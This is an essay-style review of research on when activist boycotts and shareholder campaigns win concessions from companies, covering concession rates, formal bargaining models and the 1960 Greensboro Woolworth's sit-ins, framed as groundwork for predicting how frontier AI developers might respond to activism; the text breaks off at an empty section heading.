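# When activist campaigns win concessions from companies, and what this predicts for frontier AI developers

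## What private politics is, and how often campaigns win

Private politics is the attempt to change what a company does by pressuring it directly, rather than through legislatures, regulators or courts. Activists who want a clothing brand to inspect its suppliers' factories are engaging in private politics if they picket the brand's shops until its managers agree, but not if they ask a government to require inspections. Researchers in management, sociology and economics have studied these contests since at least the 1980s, mostly in the United States and mostly by looking at consumer boycotts, and much of their work is about when companies give in. Exactly what they counted partly determines whether their findings apply to frontier AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

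The studies count campaigns, which are demands on a firm backed by a threat of harm and sometimes by a promised reward. The firm is the target, and a concession is its agreement to do all or part of what the campaign asks.

A campaign differs from customers quietly leaving because it makes a demand. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Someone who reads about bad working conditions and switches brands without saying why has exited. The firm loses a sale, but its managers cannot tell whether the customer left because of price, quality or conscience. Boycotters use exit as a way to exercise voice. They announce that they are leaving, explain why, and name the change that would bring them back.

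Private politics is harder to distinguish from lobbying. NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* describes a rally in Tallahassee where speakers discussed boycotting Florida-based companies to get legislators to repeal the state's "stand your ground" law. The boycott would have harmed the companies, but the demand was on the legislature. *A Neglected Mechanism of Social Movement Political Influence* (2014) argues more generally that movements can win reforms from government indirectly, by targeting the reforms' corporate opponents. Such campaigns use the same tactics as private politics, but their goal is a law, so a concession by the firm would not be enough.

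King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, points out that a few senior managers make a corporation's decisions, and that people who own no shares have few conventional ways to reach them. Activist groups are usually in this position. They are secondary stakeholders, with an interest in the firm but no contract with it or formal say in it, so they look for leverage from outside.

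### The parties and their tactics

The groups that run campaigns vary widely in size, structure and politics. In King's sample of US boycotts from 1990 to 2005, some sponsors reported as many as a million members, while about a third of the targets faced an informal group with no apparent structure or fewer than 50 people. One such group was a loose coalition of photographers who boycotted Eastman Kodak in 1991 over its purchase of an image library. Religious grievances were the most common cause (23%), and many of them came from the religious right. The next most common were racial discrimination (13%), the environment (11%) and labour (10%).

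A boycott asks consumers to stop buying from the target until it meets the demand. In principle the harm is lost sales, but many organisers care more about news coverage. Monroe Friedman's book on boycotts, which draws on interviews with organisers and their targets, documents a shift in emphasis from cutting sales to getting the criticism into the news.

A naming campaign relies directly on that publicity. It ties a company's name to a harm, with or without calling for a boycott. In the 1980s, the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, publicly tied Heinz, the owner of StarKist tuna, to the killing of dolphins by fishing equipment and called for a boycott. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) recounts that the group's director wanted the public to see Heinz as "the largest slaughterers of dolphins in the world" at a time when the company was presenting itself as caring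 and health-conscious. The director did not pretend that the boycott would noticeably reduce revenue.

Protest means marches, pickets, sit-ins and similar gatherings. It often accompanies other tactics, but only about 12% of the boycott announcements in King's cases came with a public demonstration. Activists often choose a target for its connection to the offender. In 1996 the Rainbow Coalition and the National Organization for Women picketed Chrysler's headquarters over sexual harassment at Mitsubishi, which had an alliance with Chrysler. UT News' *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017) gives the example of a campaign that asked advertisers to withdraw from Fox News's "O'Reilly Factor" after harassment allegations against its host.

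The shareholder proposal works through the company's own procedures. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, explain how. Under the rules in force when they wrote, anyone who had held $2,000 of a company's stock for a year could submit a written proposal for a vote at the annual meeting. Activist groups buy shares for this purpose, and in 2010 People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals reported holding stock in more than 80 companies. Managers can then do one of three things:

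- agree to the proposal, in which case the activists withdraw it before the meeting;
- refuse it but let shareholders vote;
- ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, for permission to leave it off the ballot.

Activists almost always file shareholder proposals to gain publicity and bargaining power rather than to win the vote. Of 1,181 proposals to the 250 largest US companies between 2006 and 2014, four won a majority, and even a majority almost never binds the directors. In 2003, Gillette received a proposal about environmental risk. The regulator's policy at the time would have let the company exclude proposals on that subject, but Gillette conceded and the activists withdrew theirs.

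This tactic is near the edge of the definition because it involves a government agency. But the agency only decides whether the proposal goes on the ballot. The demand is still directed at the firm, and its managers decide whether to meet it.

### How researchers build a sample

No one keeps an official register of boycotts, so researchers find them through news reports. King's assistants searched five national newspapers for every article containing the word "boycott", read each one to check that the target was a corporation, and noted when the activists had announced the boycott. They then matched each target to its financial records, which limited the sample to publicly traded companies. This produced 133 boycotts with 189 targets, since one boycott can name several firms. The statistical analysis covered 177 of these targets, after exclusions for missing data and overlapping events, such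 as an earnings announcement on the same day.

The number of boycotts found depends heavily on how widely one searches. McDonnell and King covered the same years, added *USA Today* to the same five papers, and found 195 boycotts with 237 targets. That is almost 50% more boycotts, although the two searches may have differed in other ways.

McDonnell and colleagues started instead with companies and then looked for boycotts against them. They randomly selected 300 companies that had been in the Fortune 500 at some point between 1993 and 2009, then searched a database of major newspapers and press-release wires for each company's name together with "boycott" and its variants. They found 439 articles about 210 boycotts. Over 17 years, that is about one boycott per company every 24 years, so reported boycotts were unusual even among the largest US companies.

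Press reports can also be wrong about whether a boycott took place. Garrett (1987), in *Strategic Guidelines for Responding to Consumer Boycotts*, found 38 boycotts from 1981 to 1984 in newspaper and periodical indexes and tried to telephone both sides. Garrett could not locate the boycotting group in five cases. In three of the remaining 33 (9%), the managers and the supposed leaders agreed that there had been no boycott. Studies that rely on articles alone have no comparable check.

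### What counts as a concession

A company can concede part of what a campaign demands, all of it, or more. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition demanded that Toyota withdraw an advertisement showing a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem set into a tooth. Toyota conceded in full by withdrawing it, and by King's account went further, announcing plans to raise its spending with minority-owned businesses by 35%. A concession would be partial if activists asked a retailer to drop a product everywhere and it did so in only some of its shops.

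A symbolic response addresses the criticism without changing the disputed practice. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television programmes it considered violent and anti-Christian. After two months the company paid for newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television". King treats this as image management by a company that had made no direct concession. McDonnell and King likewise distinguish concessions from the publicity that firms put out about their good works after a boycott. A researcher with a broader definition of success could have credited the activists with the Burger King advertisements, as some activists presumably would.

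The published rates hide most of these differences. McDonnell and colleagues note that researchers can typically record a firm's response to a boycott only as yes or no. "Yes" covers any concession, large or small, so the share of campaigns that got everything they asked for can be no higher than the published rate. "No" covers both firms that fought the activists and firms that ignored them. Shareholder proposals make resistance easier to identify, because a company that wants to resist one has to file a formal, public challenge.

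A concession is also only a promise. For years Nike rejected responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories. It changed course after protests at more than 40 universities that held contracts with it, and in 1999 it adopted a code of conduct for the factories. A researcher coding that year's news would have recorded a concession. McDonnell and colleagues add that Nike carried out more than 600 factory audits over the next five years, which is evidence that it acted on the code. Neither the audits nor a count of concessions shows whether the workers' conditions improved.

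### How often firms concede

McDonnell and two colleagues identified 210 boycotts, of which 47 (22.4%) ended in a concession. They describe this rate as similar to the 25% in an earlier sample that one of those colleagues, Brayden King, published in 2008. The two rates are compatible, because with 210 cases chance alone could move the figure about six percentage points either way.

The 2008 figure is less settled than its frequent citation suggests. NewsOne, quoting a summary from the Kellogg School of Management, where King teaches, reports that 53 of the 144 firms in that study (37%) conceded. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between 37% and 22.4%, because a gap that wide would occur less than one time in a hundred if both samples were random draws from the same population.

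The two figures may differ because they count different things. If a boycott names three firms and two of them give in, a researcher can record one success in one boycott or two successes among three firms. The 37% counts firms, while *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), a Kellogg School of Management news item about King's later study, applies "about 25 percent" to boycotts. In the later sample, about 36% of the targets faced a boycott aimed at several companies, which implies roughly a dozen such boycotts with five or six firms in each. If four of those had won concessions from every firm they named, they would have added more than 20 conceding firms to one count and only four boycotts to the other. This shows that the explanation is possible, but the summaries don't give the breakdown by boycott needed to confirm it. The figures may differ for some other reason, such as which cases had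 complete financial data.

The 25% figure is better sourced than the 37%, since King co-wrote the 2015 paper that repeats it. But the 37% comes with exact counts, which a press office is unlikely to have invented. The rate is probably between a fifth and a little over a third, and more likely in the lower half of that range.

Older evidence suggests a similar success rate. Friedman surveyed US boycotts from 1970 to 1980 in a 1985 article. King cites that survey, Friedman's later book and the 2008 study for the estimate that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. The agreement across decades is mildly reassuring, but it is not fully independent confirmation because the 2008 study is one of the sources for the estimate.

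None of these samples goes beyond 2009, and boycotts have since become more common. UT News argued in 2017 that the increase was probably making them less effective by overwhelming the public. King told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that companies might now do better to "wait it out". Both are informed opinions, but neither includes a more recent concession rate.

### Campaigns missing from the samples

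Every rate above describes boycotts that reached the news, which are a small and unrepresentative share. Holmes Report's *Boycotts Contest or Cave* (1992), from the public relations trade press, reports an estimate by unnamed experts that more than 300 organised boycotts of US companies were under way at any given time. UT News counts 213 in the six largest US newspapers from 1990 to 2007, or about 12 a year. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a boycott can run for years. But even if the typical boycott lasted three years, 300 at a time would mean 100 new ones each year, about eight times as many as those newspapers mentioned.

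Boycotts that got no media coverage probably did worse. McDonnell and King think it likely that no company targeted by one responded in any way. They assumed this without measuring it, but it fits King's 2008 finding that media attention raises the odds of a concession. King leaves these boycotts out on the grounds that a boycott without coverage has little chance of disrupting its target. That is reasonable in a study of what makes boycotts disruptive, but it is a serious omission for someone deciding whether to start a campaign, since failing to get coverage is one of the main ways to fail.

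Suppose newspapers report one boycott in ten, a quarter of those win something, and all other boycotts fail. Then 2.5% of all boycotts succeed.

Other omissions make the concession rate look too low, some of them because of gaps in news coverage. McDonnell and colleagues had about two articles per boycott, so if a firm quietly changed its policy a year later and no journalist followed up, a coder relying on those articles would have marked the boycott as a failure. McDonnell and King discuss newspapers' tendency to leave out details but reasonably set it aside because their own analysis did not depend on those details, whereas measuring a concession rate does depend on reporters following up.

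The larger omission is firms that give in before any boycott starts. The boycott leaders Garrett interviewed often said they had turned to a boycott only because managers would not listen to their complaints. "It is not our policy to boycott," said one, whose group would rather have negotiated. If campaigns usually develop this way, a firm that settles after the first letter or private threat never appears in a newspaper search for "boycott", and the sample is mostly firms that have already refused once. Activist leaders have a reason to describe themselves as reluctant, but their account fits the advice of some managers at the targeted firms, who recommended listening early and retreating quickly when the company is in the wrong.

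The Toyota case shows how hard it can be to tell a boycott from a threat of one. King records that a boycott had already begun when the company withdrew its advertisement, while NewsOne writes that Jackson's group had threatened one. If Toyota had yielded to the same threat made in private, the data would be missing one of the clearest wins.

Counting these early settlements could raise the success rate considerably. If 25 of 100 reported boycotts succeeded and another 100 firms gave way in private, activists would have won 125 of 200 disputes, or 62.5%. Adding the 900 unreported failures from the earlier example would lower the rate to about 11%. Nobody has measured either missing group, so the true success rate of private politics could be well above or well below the published figures. The rate of about one in four applies only to disputes in which activists went public against a large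 listed company, often after it had turned them away in private, and a major news outlet reported the dispute.

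## Bargaining between an activist group and a firm

A firm facing a campaign has to compare the losses from doing what the activists ask with the losses they will inflict if it refuses. Baron and Diermeier's *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2005) presents a formal model based on that comparison, and the political scientist Joseph Luders's account of why movements win rests on a similar one. The model also covers how activists choose whom to target and how much to ask for.

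### The basic model

The activist group moves first. It picks a target and announces a demand, a reward the firm will get for complying, and a harm it will suffer for refusing. The reward might be public praise, a seal of approval or a promise to leave the firm alone. The harm might be a boycott, bad publicity or student protests that get in the way of recruitment. The offer is take-it-or-leave-it, and the firm accepts if

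concession cost − reward ≤ threatened harm

where the concession cost is the profit it would lose by moving from its current practices to the ones demanded.

The group doesn't know what kind of firm it is dealing with. With probability p the firm is responsive, meaning that it makes this comparison and acts on it. Otherwise it is recalcitrant and refuses on principle, whatever the threat. The group's expected payoff is therefore

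p × (value of the new practices − cost of the reward) + (1 − p) × (value of the old practices − cost of the harm).

The group spends resources on the reward only if the firm gives in, and on the harm only if the firm refuses. Most of the model's results follow from this. If a firm is almost certain to concede, the group will probably never have to carry out its threat, so it can threaten a large harm and demand a large concession.

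The group asks for the most a responsive firm will concede, so the firm is indifferent between accepting and refusing. Either way, it ends up worse off by the full amount of the threatened harm. Baron and Diermeier compare this to extortion and contrast it with an ordinary contract, which both sides sign because they expect to gain.

For sharper predictions they work through a special case. The group's benefit and the firm's cost both rise in proportion to the change in practices, while the group's cost of supplying rewards or harm rises with the square of the amount. Let γ be the value the group puts on each unit of change and η the cost of that unit to the firm. Let α and β measure how expensive it is for the group to supply rewards and harm. The best reward r and threat h are then

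r = γ / (2ηα)

h = pγ / (2ηβ(1 − p))

and the best demand is the firm's current practices plus (r + h)/η. In other words, the group adds up what it can offer and what it can threaten, and asks for as much change as the total will buy.

Halving the campaign cost parameter β doubles the threat and raises the demand. Baron and Diermeier suggest that the internet had this kind of effect by making supporters cheaper to reach and organise. The firm's cost of change has a stronger effect. If each unit of change costs the firm twice as much, the best additional change to ask for falls to a quarter of its previous size, because the same pressure wins less change and the group also chooses to apply less pressure.

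The threat is proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that the firm is responsive, so it triples when p rises from 50% to 75%. Firms with a reputation for giving in should therefore face harsher campaigns. At p = 1 the formula gives an infinite threat and an infinite demand, so the group's budget has to set the limit. The Rainforest Action Network (RAN), the environmental group behind most of the paper's cases, expected a campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year, out of an annual budget of $2 million to $2.5 million.

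In the special case, a firm with better current practices faces a higher demand, but the group asks for the same amount of additional change and gains as much from campaigning, so a good record doesn't protect the firm. This result assumes that the group values every improvement equally. If it values each further improvement less, it asks for less additional change from firms with better practices. The general model doesn't determine whether activists should prefer to target the worst offender or a fairly decent firm, so answering that requires evidence on which firms are targeted.

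RAN's choice of Ford over General Motors for a climate campaign shows how these considerations combine. Ford was easier to harm because it had one prominent brand, while General Motors had many. Its chairman, Bill Ford, had supported environmental causes, which suggested a higher p. RAN also noted that Ford had the worst fleet fuel economy of the US carmakers, a reason that does not clearly fit the model.

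The model also helps explain why campaigns rely much more on threats than on rewards. RAN doubted that its praise would help a company sell anything, so applying pressure through rewards took a lot of resources. Groups also pick targets they expect to concede, and threats against those targets take the fewest resources. And a reward without a threat would make the objectionable business more profitable, which might attract more investment.

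### A simplified example

Suppose that agreeing to a demand of size x costs a firm x² million dollars, so each further step is more expensive than the last. If a group threatens to cause $36 million of harm, the firm will accept any demand up to 6, because 6² = 36. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores the group's own costs.

Now suppose the managers think there is only a 25% chance that the group will carry out its threat. The expected harm is 9, so they will accept a demand of at most 3. If the group also offers a reward of 7, and the managers are certain it will deliver, the limit rises to 4, since 16 − 7 = 9.

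If the group loses three quarters of its credibility, its demand falls by only half, because the first steps cost the firm less than later ones. But getting the demand back to 6 by threats alone would be hard, because at 25% credibility the group would have to threaten harm of 144.

The reward has to be credible too. Baron and Diermeier consider a group that might fail to raise the money for either the reward or the harm. If the 25% applied to both, the firm would compare its costs with a quarter of 43, and its limit would be about 3.3 instead of 4.

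### Credibility and toughness

Once a firm has refused, carrying out the threat costs the group money and, in a one-off encounter, can no longer change the firm's answer. When groups do it anyway, the reason is usually reputation. Activist groups run many campaigns, while most firms are targets only occasionally, so the groups have more opportunity to build a reputation and more use for one. RAN campaigned for eight years against two Mitsubishi companies even though it was clear early on that significant change was unlikely. The campaign looks like a poor use of money against Mitsubishi alone, but it gave later targets reason to believe that RAN would persist. The home improvement chain Lowe's agreed to stop selling wood from old-growth forests before RAN had run any of the advertisements it had prepared. Carrying out a threat can also recover part of its cost by attracting press coverage,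 which helps with fundraising.

The firm also has to believe the group's promise to stop. Baron and Diermeier show why in a version of their model where the firm can spend money to defeat the campaign. If the group will demand as much as it can after winning, a responsive firm always fights first, because conceding immediately would hurt it as much as the whole threatened harm. If the group can commit to not exploiting a victory, responsive firms concede at once and only recalcitrant ones fight.

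In this version, the campaign's chance of success is θh/(θh + f), where θ is public sympathy for the cause, h is the size of the threat, and f is how hard the firm fights. When each unit of fighting costs the same, a larger threat doesn't improve the group's chances, because the firm fights proportionally harder. More public sympathy does improve them, as does anything that makes fighting more expensive for the firm. The exact result depends on a formula chosen for convenience, but it is a reason to doubt that bigger threats always work better.

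Firms also have an incentive to build a reputation for toughness, because responsive firms face harsher campaigns. Some firms fight shareholder proposals and sue regulators because that is how they always operate. Softer firms can copy them at some cost, and if enough do, activists can't easily tell the two apart. This imitation leads to milder campaigns against the soft firms that copy and harsher ones against the tough firms. Activism can therefore make firms more combative, including towards government. Because soft firms may be imitating tough ones, public defiance is weak evidence of what a firm would do under real pressure.

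### Reform before a campaign starts

A firm can also avoid a campaign by reforming before one starts. If the group can commit to leaving reformed firms alone, a fairly small reform is enough. In the special case, the group accepts a fraction p/2 of the change it would have demanded, because a campaign would cost money and might fail. If the probability p that the firm is responsive is 60%, the group accepts 30% of that change.

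If the group can't credibly promise not to demand more after an early reform, the firm gains nothing by reforming early. The group accepts the improvement and then campaigns for the same amount again on top of it, an example of a hold-up problem. One group's promise also doesn't bind the others. After Starbucks reached accommodations with moderate groups, for example, more radical ones targeted it.

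When the group can campaign against only one of two similar firms, each firm can gain by reforming a little more than the other. Baron and Diermeier conclude that this competition would push both firms past what the group would have demanded in a campaign, but their own formulas don't support this. To avoid a campaign, a firm will make changes costing at most h, whereas a campaign extracts changes costing h + r, so each firm should stop short of the campaign demand. The two reforms together would still exceed what one campaign could win, as long as the threatened harm (h) is larger than the reward (r). Even that may be too optimistic for the activists. Both firms pay for their reforms and one is targeted anyway, so a firm that expects to be the target would do better not to reform in advance.

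Firms can avoid the race by agreeing on a common standard. The US forest products industry created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which over 90% of the industry's members joined. Citigroup and three other banks drew up the Equator Principles for project finance while the Rainforest Action Network (RAN) was campaigning against the banking sector.

Amer and Bonardi point out that research has concentrated on how firms react to attacks, although reforms made in anticipation of them might matter more for an industry's practices. Those reforms don't appear in newspaper searches for boycotts. If groups target firms they expect to yield, the published concession rate of roughly one in four presumably also overstates how likely a randomly chosen firm would be to concede to the same campaign.

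### How a confrontational group helps a moderate one

Some activist groups never make threats and instead offer firms expertise and endorsements, but they may still depend on other groups' threats. A radical group can increase what a moderate group obtains, or make the moderate group look more appealing, which sociologists call the "radical flank effect."

Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, modelled this as a bidding game with two firms and two groups. The cooperative group can work with only one firm, and the confrontational group attacks the other, so each firm offers reforms in order to be chosen. If there is no favouritism or uncertainty, a firm will offer reforms costing up to the value of the endorsement plus the harm it would avoid. The cooperative group therefore gets more when the confrontational group poses a greater threat, which gives it a reason to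 help fund the attacks. Donors can fund them on its behalf. In 2013 the Tides Foundation gave $97,000 to RAN, a confrontational group, and over $100,000 to each of several others, including the cooperative Environmental Defense Fund. Tides thus supported both kinds of group, but the grants don't show that it intended to use one to strengthen the other.

The researchers then ran an online experiment about a fictional internet privacy dispute, with 837 usable responses. Participants playing a firm faced threatened harms of $30, $45 and $52, and an endorsement was worth $20. The predicted offers equalled the harm plus the value of the endorsement: $50, $65 and $72. Average offers rose with the harm but were $8 to $14 below the predictions. The researchers attribute this shortfall to uncertainty about which firm the cooperative group would favour.

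The increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers excluded participants who lowered their offers as the harm rose. These participants might have misunderstood the game, but excluding them biases the sample toward showing an increase.

The choices of participants who played activists are more informative. Of those playing the cooperative group, 69% picked the firm that already had a basic privacy policy, even though the computer drew both firms' offers from the same distribution. When participants playing the confrontational group could set a separate budget for each firm, they spent about $12 against the firm with the policy and $21 against its rival. This fits poorly with Baron and Diermeier's prediction that firms that look soft attract harsher campaigns.

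Thirty-two percent of the cooperative players gave nothing to the confrontational group, although a $10 contribution would have increased its threat by $15. Baron and colleagues interpret this as a failure to notice the benefit, but some players may have noticed it and not wanted to pay for an attack.

The experiment can't show whether real firms yield to radicals, because its rules assumed the targeted firm would concede. The researchers say they wanted to measure these behaviours, not test the theory. The participants were members of the public who earned between $1.00 and $1.50 each, not executives or professional campaigners.

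In practice, a moderate partner offers a company limited protection. Walmart began working with the Environmental Defense Fund in 2005, which may have deterred some environmental campaigners, but union-backed groups kept targeting it for opposing unions. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals worked with McDonald's for nine years, then ended the truce in 2009 over how to slaughter chickens. The model also leaves out the possibility that radicals discredit everyone who shares their cause.

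### Reputation that builds and erodes

In Baron and Diermeier's basic model, the group harms the firm only after bargaining fails. *Corporate Reputational Dynamics, Private Regulation, and Activist Pressure* (Abito, Besanko and Diermeier, 2016) describes how the harm itself can improve a firm's conduct. A firm builds its reputation through good conduct, but each further improvement is worth less to it, so it may reduce its efforts as its reputation grows. When activists damage that reputation, the firm again has more to gain from good conduct.

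Activists can damage a firm's reputation slightly through criticism, or severely through confrontation, which can set off a crisis. More patient or more passionate activists rely more on confrontation. Activists are also more likely to confront patient firms whose brands depend heavily on being seen as good citizens.

A simpler three-period model by Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2014), in *Private Politics and Public Interest*, separates two effects. During a campaign, the firm does more good works than it otherwise would, as insurance against losing its reputation. If it loses some reputation anyway, it works harder afterwards to rebuild it. Both effects depend on the assumption of diminishing returns to reputation. If each gain were worth more than the last, activists would do better to help the firm build its reputation.

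In these models, the firm behaves somewhat better for as long as the pressure lasts, without ever accepting a demand. A researcher who records concessions as yes or no could easily miss this change.

### Regulation, lobbying and polarisation

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) adds a regulator to the bargaining between activists and a firm. The firm can reform at any time, the government can impose rules, and the activists can start a boycott and call it off. If the regulator is inactive, firms reform to prevent or end boycotts, and private politics benefits activists at the firms' expense. But if the regulator is active, firms reform to avoid regulation, and private politics helps firms and hurts activists.

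The reversal makes sense if voluntary reform replaces stricter law, and experiments support that mechanism. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. Winning a concession can therefore set back the campaign's broader cause.

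Egorov and Harstad also expect competition to matter. In LSE USAPP's *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly* (2018), they argue that where close substitutes exist, consumers can easily join a boycott and the firm may never get them back. They cite the successful 1995 campaign against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar oil storage tank, during which sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by 40% at one point. They contrast this with Nestlé, which they describe as dominant in its markets and which withstood more than a decade of boycotts over infant formula until regulators in many places stepped in. The comparison fits the theory, but disposing of one tank differently was also a much smaller concession than changing how a global company marketed a product.

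Firms can also try to influence the regulator. Lyon and Maxwell (2025), in *Political Polarization and Nonmarket Strategy over the Policy Life Cycle*, model an issue in two phases. At first, public concern is too low for legislation, so activists can only press firms directly. Later, a law becomes possible and the industry can lobby against it. As concern rises, the industry resists campaigns less, and lobbying becomes more expensive and less common. Polarisation delays public consensus. It also makes activists campaign harder and the industry resist more, so its overall effect on concessions isn't obvious.

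Lyon and Maxwell's most useful result for predicting concessions is that the ability to lobby in the second phase makes the industry more resistant in both phases, even though there is no bill to lobby against in the first. The threat of regulation should therefore make firms reform when they expect the law to pass, but firms that expect to block it have less reason to give activists anything now.

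### Weak points in the assumptions

These models mostly treat the firm as a single decision-maker maximising its profit. RAN hoped that Citigroup's board would approve the agreement that ended its campaign, but did not get its approval. When Baron and Diermeier wrote, no target had accepted a legally enforceable agreement with RAN. RAN's deal was with the managers, and their successors could have abandoned it. Managers also have their own interests. Activists sometimes criticise executives by name, and an executive who is tired of this might concede when shareholders would rather fight. Another might refuse out of pride when conceding would be cheaper, and would simply count as recalcitrant in the model.

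The basic model also assumes that both sides know the concession cost and the size of the threatened harm, and that the group is unsure only whether the firm is responsive. In practice, the group might badly misjudge how seriously managers take its threat. In the example, a group that believes its threat of 36 is fully credible will demand 6. If the managers think the threat has only a 25% chance of being carried out, they will refuse, although they would have accepted a demand of 3. Both sides end up worse off than they needed to be, and the firm looks more stubborn than it is. Real bargaining reduces this problem because the parties can settle for part of the demand, which a take-it-or-leave-it offer doesn't allow.

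The assumption I would expect to fail most often is that the group can stop the harm.

Some of the harm from a campaign can outlast a concession, because bad publicity stays online and customers who have switched brands may not come back. Suppose that 20 of the 36 in the example would persist. Only the remaining 16 gives the firm a reason to concede, so its limit falls from 6 to 4. A loosely organised campaign may also have nobody who can call it off. Small or informal groups led the boycotts of about a third of the targets in King's sample. If managers think the attacks will continue whatever they agree to, even a very large threat gives them no reason to concede.

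## The cost of disruption against the cost of conceding

In the bargaining model, whether a firm concedes depends only on the gap between the cost of conceding and the harm it expects from refusing. Joseph Luders, who studied how businesses in the southern United States responded to the civil rights movement, argued that the size of each cost matters too. Two shops can have the same gap, but if one would lose almost nothing either way and the other would lose heavily either way, their owners will probably behave very differently.

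Disruption costs are the losses a movement causes, directly or indirectly, while its target refuses its demands. Concession costs are the target's actual or anticipated losses from complying. For a shop with a whites-only lunch counter, the disruption cost was mainly the trade it lost because of protests, and the concession cost was mainly the trade it might lose from white customers if it served Black ones. Outsiders can change these costs too. For example, segregationists raised the concession cost by threatening to boycott any shop that gave in.

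### Four types of response

Luders sorted targets into four types, which Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set out roughly as follows:

| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: opposes the movement firmly |
| **High disruption cost** | Accommodator: concedes | Vacillator: wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

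Woolworth's, a national chain of variety stores, was a conformer until 1960. It let each store follow local practice, so its lunch counters were integrated in the North and segregated in the South. Either policy cost a store little as long as neighbouring businesses did the same and nobody protested.

Sidney Smyer, a property magnate in Birmingham, Alabama, was probably an accommodator. ArcaMax's *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons* describes how he gave way during a boycott in 1963 and led the local elite's push for integration, while saying "I'm still a segregationist". Calling him an accommodator assumes that integration would have cost Birmingham's business leaders little. *The Calculus of Compromise* (Luders, 2010) argues that this was true of most white southerners, who preferred segregation although few gained much from it materially.

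Luders found the fiercest resistance among interests that had a lot to lose by conceding and little to fear from protest. Farms and factories, for instance, were harder to disrupt than downtown shops because they didn't depend on local walk-in customers. Some shops and restaurants also fit at least part of this pattern. When the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned segregation in places such as restaurants and hotels, open defiance came mainly from small towns and rural areas that had seen no sit-ins, according to the economic historian Gavin Wright in *The Regional Economic Impact of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (2015). Wright doesn't measure how much those owners expected to lose by complying, so it's only clear that they had little to fear from protest.

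Turner and De Fazio's example of a vacillator is the government of Northern Ireland in 1968. Civil rights marchers demanded fair access to public housing and votes for all adults in local elections. The British prime minister threatened to cut the Northern Irish government's funding and to impose the voting reform himself. But granting the reform risked violence from the government's loyalist supporters and the loss of their votes. In November the government banned most marches in Derry for a month, then announced reforms to housing and a few other matters, but did not grant votes for all adults.

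### The Greensboro sit-ins

On 1 February 1960, four Black students bought small items at the Woolworth's in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat down at its whites-only lunch counter and asked for service. The manager, Clarence Harris, advised a clerk to ignore them, hoping they would get bored. Two days later, students occupied 63 of the 65 seats.

Alston recounts in *Greensboro Sit-Ins at Woolworth’s, February-July 1960* that the students paused their demonstrations on 20 February for talks led by a city councillor, but local business owners made no real effort to compromise. Demonstrations resumed on 1 April, and as many as 1,200 students picketed businesses in the city. On 25 July the store began serving Black customers at the counter, starting with three of its employees.

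The protests cost the store about $200,000 in sales in 1960, according to Object of History's *Segregation is Wrong*. Sales fell by 20%, which implies normal sales of about $1 million a year, and profits fell by 50%. The online encyclopedia NCpedia also gives the $200,000 figure but reports that sales fell by 50%, which would imply normal sales of only about $400,000. One account may have confused sales with profits, or the two may cover different periods. The Census Bureau (2025) reports that the store had lost more than $200,000 by July. If a store with normal sales of $1 million a year lost $200,000 between February and July, its sales in those months would have been roughly 40% below normal.

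Profits can easily fall faster than sales, because a store still has to pay its rent and most of its wages. Suppose the store kept 30 cents of every dollar of sales after paying for the goods. If it lost $200,000 in sales, it would lose $60,000 in profit, or half of a normal profit of $120,000.

Most of the lost trade probably came from white customers. Harris estimated that Black customers accounted for only 5% of the store's business, so even if all of them had stayed away, they would explain only a quarter of a 20% fall in sales. Harris may have underestimated their share, but it would have had to be four times as high to explain the whole loss. Many of the other customers who stayed away presumably had no objection to segregation and wanted to avoid the conflict. The students could therefore reduce sales by far more than their own community spent at the store.

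Harris also expected conceding to be expensive. In *Curly Harris Papers* (Byrne, 2015), Jibreel Khazan, one of the four students, recalled Harris saying on the first day, "I can't serve you because the other stores, they will get my business". Khazan was speaking 55 years later, but store owners said similar things at the time. Two Nashville department store owners told activists in late 1959 that desegregation would lose them more business than it gained. The owner of another Greensboro store feared it would ruin the whole shopping district.

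How much a store stood to lose by desegregating depended on what its rivals did. White customers who objected to an integrated lunch counter could go elsewhere only if other counters stayed segregated. In Austin, the managers of Woolworth's and Kress, another chain, refused to desegregate unless locally owned stores joined them. Six Nashville stores solved the problem by desegregating together on a trial basis, without publicity.

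By July, the store had been losing money for months, and the company had cut Harris's salary as a result. The regional office had ordered the store to integrate but let Harris choose the date. The counter at the Woolworth's in nearby Winston-Salem had already opened to Black customers, so Greensboro would not be going first. The cost of disruption had risen and the expected cost of conceding had probably fallen, so we can't tell from this case which change mattered more.

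Southern merchants had greatly overestimated the cost of conceding. Wright reports in *Southern Business and Public Accommodations* that by the summer of 1963, merchants in most large southern cities had found that white customers reacted much more mildly than they had feared and that desegregation was good for business. Wright finds it puzzling that profit-seeking businesses had to suffer heavy losses before they would adopt a policy that benefited them. A likely explanation is that no store wanted to risk desegregating alone. Early concessions then gave other managers evidence they could not easily have obtained otherwise.

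These local agreements did not replace legislation, though voluntary reform sometimes does. Progress had almost stopped by late 1963, with some businesses integrated and others nearby still segregated. National chains worried that a partial settlement would put the firms that complied at a disadvantage, and they told the Kennedy administration so. A law covering everyone reduced the cost of conceding, since customers who disliked integration would have fewer other places to go. When the House of Representatives debated the relevant part of the Civil Rights Act, almost no organised business group opposed it.

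### Measuring the costs before the outcome

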